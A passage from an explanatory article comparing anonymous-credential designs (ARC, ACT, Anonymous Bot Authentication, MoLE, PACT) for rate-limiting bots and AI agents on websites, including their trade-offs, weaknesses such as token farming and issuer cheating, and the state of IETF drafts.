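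This removes the rollback problem that CACTI needs a monotonic counter to solve. An agent that starts with a balance of 100 searches and makes 37 holds a credential worth 63. Because the client stores the balance, its operator could restore a backup from when it was 100, but the website has already recorded that credential's nullifier and will refuse it. Copying the credential to ten machines also fails, because once an agent spends one copy, the website will refuse the others.

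| With a limit of 100 an hour | Privacy Pass tokens | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user collects | 100 signatures | One credential | One credential |
| Requests at two websites that accept it | 100 in total | 100 at each | 100 in total, if both draw on the same balance |
| Several requests at once | Yes | Yes | No, each must finish before the next |
| Can the website change the allowance during the hour? | No | No, the issuer fixes it in advance | Yes, whenever it replaces the credential |

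In their present form, ARC and ACT both require a website to have the issuer's private key to check a credential. Cloudflare says, for example, that only websites behind Cloudflare could accept a credential it issued. Versions whose credentials anyone can check are possible, but they require more computation. Until someone deploys them, small websites would depend on a large intermediary to issue and check credentials for them.

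### Anonymous Bot Authentication

Rescorla and Barnes combine several of these parts in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, whose second version appeared in July 2026. The draft separates the party that vouches for a bot, called the anchor, from the party that sets a website's limit, called the moderator. The website can be its own moderator or work with a separate one.

A bot's operator first registers with an anchor and shows that the bot meets the anchor's policy, which might require a registered company, a domain name or a payment of $100. The anchor then gives the bot a signed endorsement. On its first visit to the ticket site, the bot proves in zero knowledge that it holds an endorsement from that anchor, without showing the endorsement. It also sends a nullifier that depends on the endorsement, the moderator's domain name and the current time window. If the bot tries to enrol again in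 the same window, the nullifier is the same, so the moderator refuses.

Scrappy uses the same technique for every request. Here the bot uses it once to get an ACT credential, which it then uses for later requests. Rescorla and Barnes chose this because general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs take far more computing and data than ACT. The moderator decides how many requests a credential allows, but every bot from the same anchor must get the same number, since the moderator can't tell them apart.

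The design lets a website set limits on each bot, show bots and people different content, and make access conditional. It doesn't let the website identify individual bots, so the website can't keep a list of banned bots or audit what a particular bot did. Rescorla and Barnes say this is intentional, because they also want to stop websites from discriminating against individual bots.

The draft lists several weaknesses. If registration is cheap and the standards are low, one bot can obtain several credentials. Two bots that visit different websites can also collude, presumably by lending each other their unused allowances. Patterns of abuse, such as trying stolen passwords, become harder to spot. The draft includes a warning that it has not had significant security analysis. It also records an unresolved question about the protocol it builds on, whose nullifier doesn't appear to include the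 moderator's identity. This might prevent a bot from using one endorsement at two websites.

What counts as one bot depends on who registers. If an agent platform registers itself, all its users share one allowance, which is far too strict for a platform with 10,000 users. A per-user limit requires an endorsement for each user, with the platform or another company as the anchor.

### MoLE and the hidden anchor

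*Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, by Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026) of Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare, describes the underlying protocol. MoLE is for people as well as bots. In one example, a user delegates some browsing to an agent in the browser, and the agent presents the user's credential. The moderator can't tell from the credential whether the agent or the user made the request. If the agent breaks the rules, the moderator reduces the user's allowance without the website learning who the user is. Websites that want a separate limit for agents could require credentials from a separate set of anchors.

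This handles the second copy of an agent better than an attested log does. Two copies that draw on one user's credential share one balance, wherever they run. But each endorsement yields an independent credential, and Schlesinger and colleagues give the resulting bound. If a malicious user can make *X* requests before losing a credential and holds *E* endorsements, then

total access = *X* × *E*.

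The limit is calculated as it is for a fleet of devices, with endorsements in place of chips. If each endorsement allows 100 requests an hour, 50 endorsements allow 5,000. Those 50 would cost $5,000 from an anchor that charges $100 each. They would cost about $5, at the average price the Cambridge team found, from an anchor that endorses anyone with an account verified by a British phone number. Both sets of credentials look equally valid to the website. A chip is bought once, so its cost per request falls the longer it is used. An endorsement may need renewing, and a recurring fee would keep its cost per request from falling in the same way.

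Unlike the basic version of *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, MoLE conceals which anchor endorsed a client. The moderator learns only that the anchor is on its list of accepted ones. This keeps a website from treating customers of one anchor worse than those of another, but it also makes a careless anchor hard to find. Schlesinger and colleagues say that a moderator can stop trusting an anchor that issues bad endorsements, which requires knowing which anchor issued them. They plan to measure abuse per anchor with private statistics, but that part of the draft is still a placeholder.

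A stolen anchor key would be worse than a careless anchor, because the thief could produce unlimited endorsements and enrol at every moderator that trusts the anchor. Schlesinger and colleagues accept that this would defeat the rate limit. Someone who stole a single user's credential could spend only that user's remaining balance.

Both designs are at an early stage. The MoLE architecture draft is dated July 6, 2026. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and the IETF has not endorsed this one. It has created a mailing list for MoLE, but not a working group. Unless new versions are submitted, the MoLE draft will expire on January 7, 2027, and *Anonymous Bot Authentication* will expire on January 20, 2027.

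### What became of PACT

MoLE grew out of Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), a proposal that drew much more attention. Cloudflare announced PACT with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify on June 22, 2026. Websites with "strong knowledge of 'personhood'" would issue anonymous tokens, and a user's browser would present them to other websites to show that a human is involved. The partners committed to developing the protocol and submitting it for standardisation, but gave no date.

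The announcement left "personhood" undefined. TechSpot reports that the technical proposal covers AI agents that run in a browser under the user's supervision, and that it should not exclude particular devices or browsers. A token from such a browser would show that someone had a trusted account but, like Apple's tokens, couldn't show that a person made the request. This matters little for a rate limit, which depends on how many allowances exist, not on who makes each request.

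PACT was still not live on July 31, when Manic (2026) advised website owners in *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet* to decide how to treat people and agents. The MoLE drafts give PACT a technical form it lacked in June, but they have no official standing yet.

Rijo reports that Cloudflare's November post announces a coalition for "Trusted Agent Delegation", without naming its members, which will take its work to standards bodies. Its guiding principle is that a website should be able to recognise users who act through an agent and hold them accountable, as it could if they visited directly. Depending on how the coalition interprets "recognise", this could be compatible with anonymous credentials or replace them with identified ones. Becker sets out a four-level scale of user identity, so Cloudflare apparently expects websites to want different amounts of identity information.

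### Where "pick two" applies

According to a Cloudflare slogan, a system can't be decentralized, anonymous and accountable all at once. The open web lacks accountability, and requiring logins removes anonymity. A system that is both anonymous and accountable probably needs rules and someone to enforce them. The nearest precedent Cloudflare gives is the certificate authority system, which makes websites accountable, but the company knows of no widely deployed equivalent for visitors.

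This is an observation about existing systems, not a proof, and all three properties come in degrees. The MoLE formula shows how they conflict. If the ticket site accepts one anchor, a user with one endorsement gets 100 searches an hour. If the site accepts ten anchors to avoid depending on any one of them, a user with accounts at all ten gets 1,000. The site could prevent this by recognising the user across anchors, but then the user would no longer be anonymous. Rescorla and Barnes also prefer few anchors, or at least few policies, so that bots don't have to register somewhere new for every website.

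Cloudflare nevertheless concludes that decentralization is mandatory on the open web, and it wants the other two properties as well. It admits it doesn't fully know how to build such a system. In the meantime, it proposes to test systems by whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device and browser, use any operating system, and still get access to the web. A system that accepted only manufacturers' attestation would fail the test.

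ARC, ACT and MoLE pass this test as designed, because an anchor can vouch for a client on any grounds it chooses. But the protocols can't stop websites from accepting only anchors that check devices. Cloudflare acknowledges the danger that a system built to prove one thing about visitors can later be used to prove others, including that they own an approved device or have an Apple or Google account.

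### Token farms and the way back to hardware

Rudis thinks this outcome is likely. The day after the PACT announcement, Rudis argued that any valuable token that works on other websites will attract a market. People will farm and sell tokens, and malware on trusted machines will collect them for whoever pays. The obvious remedy is to limit how many tokens each client can draw, but the issuer then needs something stable to count against. The natural candidate is attested hardware, which would bring back the approach that made Web Environment Integrity fail.

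Mozilla's *PACT* (2026) comes closest to a reply, though it doesn't address Rudis. Mozilla agrees that a rate limit has to depend on something scarce, or attackers will create as many identities as they need. But it argues that hardware is only one option, since email addresses, phone numbers, paid subscriptions and even well-kept free accounts are also hard to produce in bulk. Mozilla expects to avoid handing control to device manufacturers by having many parties offer such signals and letting each website choose among them.

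Mozilla is right that the stable identifier need not be a chip. An agent platform can count requests against a paid account without revealing the account to the website. But the options on Mozilla's list vary widely in strength. Cloudflare warns in its documentation that disposable email services let attackers create thousands of unique accounts. Phone verification is also cheap in some countries. A paid subscription is much stronger, since an attacker pays the same price as an honest user for each one, but it excludes people who can't or won't pay. A website under heavy attack would have good reason to accept only subscriptions and hardware. Rudis's prediction is therefore economically plausible, though the cryptography doesn't require it.

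Limits on issuance also reduce what a farm can earn. Someone who sells their credential for an hour can sell at most 100 requests and has none left for themselves. A buyer who wants 5,000 requests needs 50 sellers. Like the cost of a chip in Scrappy, these limits put a price on each extra allowance but don't prevent the trade.

Rudis also describes a "ratchet" that no protocol can fix. Tokens at first spare people a CAPTCHA. As more visitors carry them, website operators grow more suspicious of those who don't, until a visitor without a token can barely get in, even though nobody decided to make tokens compulsory. Archivists, security researchers and people with unusual browsers would suffer most, because they may have no relationship with an issuer. Rudis wants a firm promise that websites will never penalise a visitor for lacking a token.

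That promise would protect these visitors, but it would also prevent a strict limit on agents, because an agent that has used its 100 requests could discard its credential and continue as an ordinary visitor. CACTI has the same gap when a website falls back on CAPTCHAs. As a compromise, a website could require tokens only for actions such as buying tickets or posting, and leave reading open to everyone.

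### Who limits enrolment

Like CACTI and Scrappy, the drafts require trust in a party that limits enrolment. But they have no chip for that party to check, and no manufacturer's guarantee that each device has its own key. The limit therefore depends on how well someone can tell users apart.

| | CACTI | Scrappy | ACT credential from an agent platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the enrolling party checks | The device's attestation | The chip's endorsement key | The user's account |
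| What protects the count | The TEE and its monotonic counter | The website's log | The website's list of used nullifiers |
| What a thief gains from one client's secret | Unlimited actions until revocation | One action per window | The rest of that user's balance |
| What a dishonest enrolling party can do | Issue keys to programs that don't count | Give one device many credentials | Invent users |

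The last row matters most when the agent platform vouches for its own users. Cloudflare argues that a platform would enforce the limit to protect its reputation, because an issuer could stop trusting a platform that hands out too many tokens. But the issuer would have trouble noticing. Suppose a platform has 10,000 users, each entitled to 100 tokens an hour, and only 1,000 of them are active. Each hour, the platform could give the inactive users' 900,000 tokens to a favoured customer without inventing users or exceeding its total allowance. The website would see valid tokens that it can't link, as if they came from thousands of ordinary users.

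A platform has more reason to cheat than Intel does, because it earns money from customers whose agents get more done, while Intel has no stake in how many tickets an agent searches for. An outside anchor, such as a bank or a phone company, would also have less reason to cheat than a platform. It would have to count the endorsements it gives each customer, and websites would have to trust that count or find a way to audit it. The MoLE draft requires anchors to keep such records but doesn't say who should inspect them.
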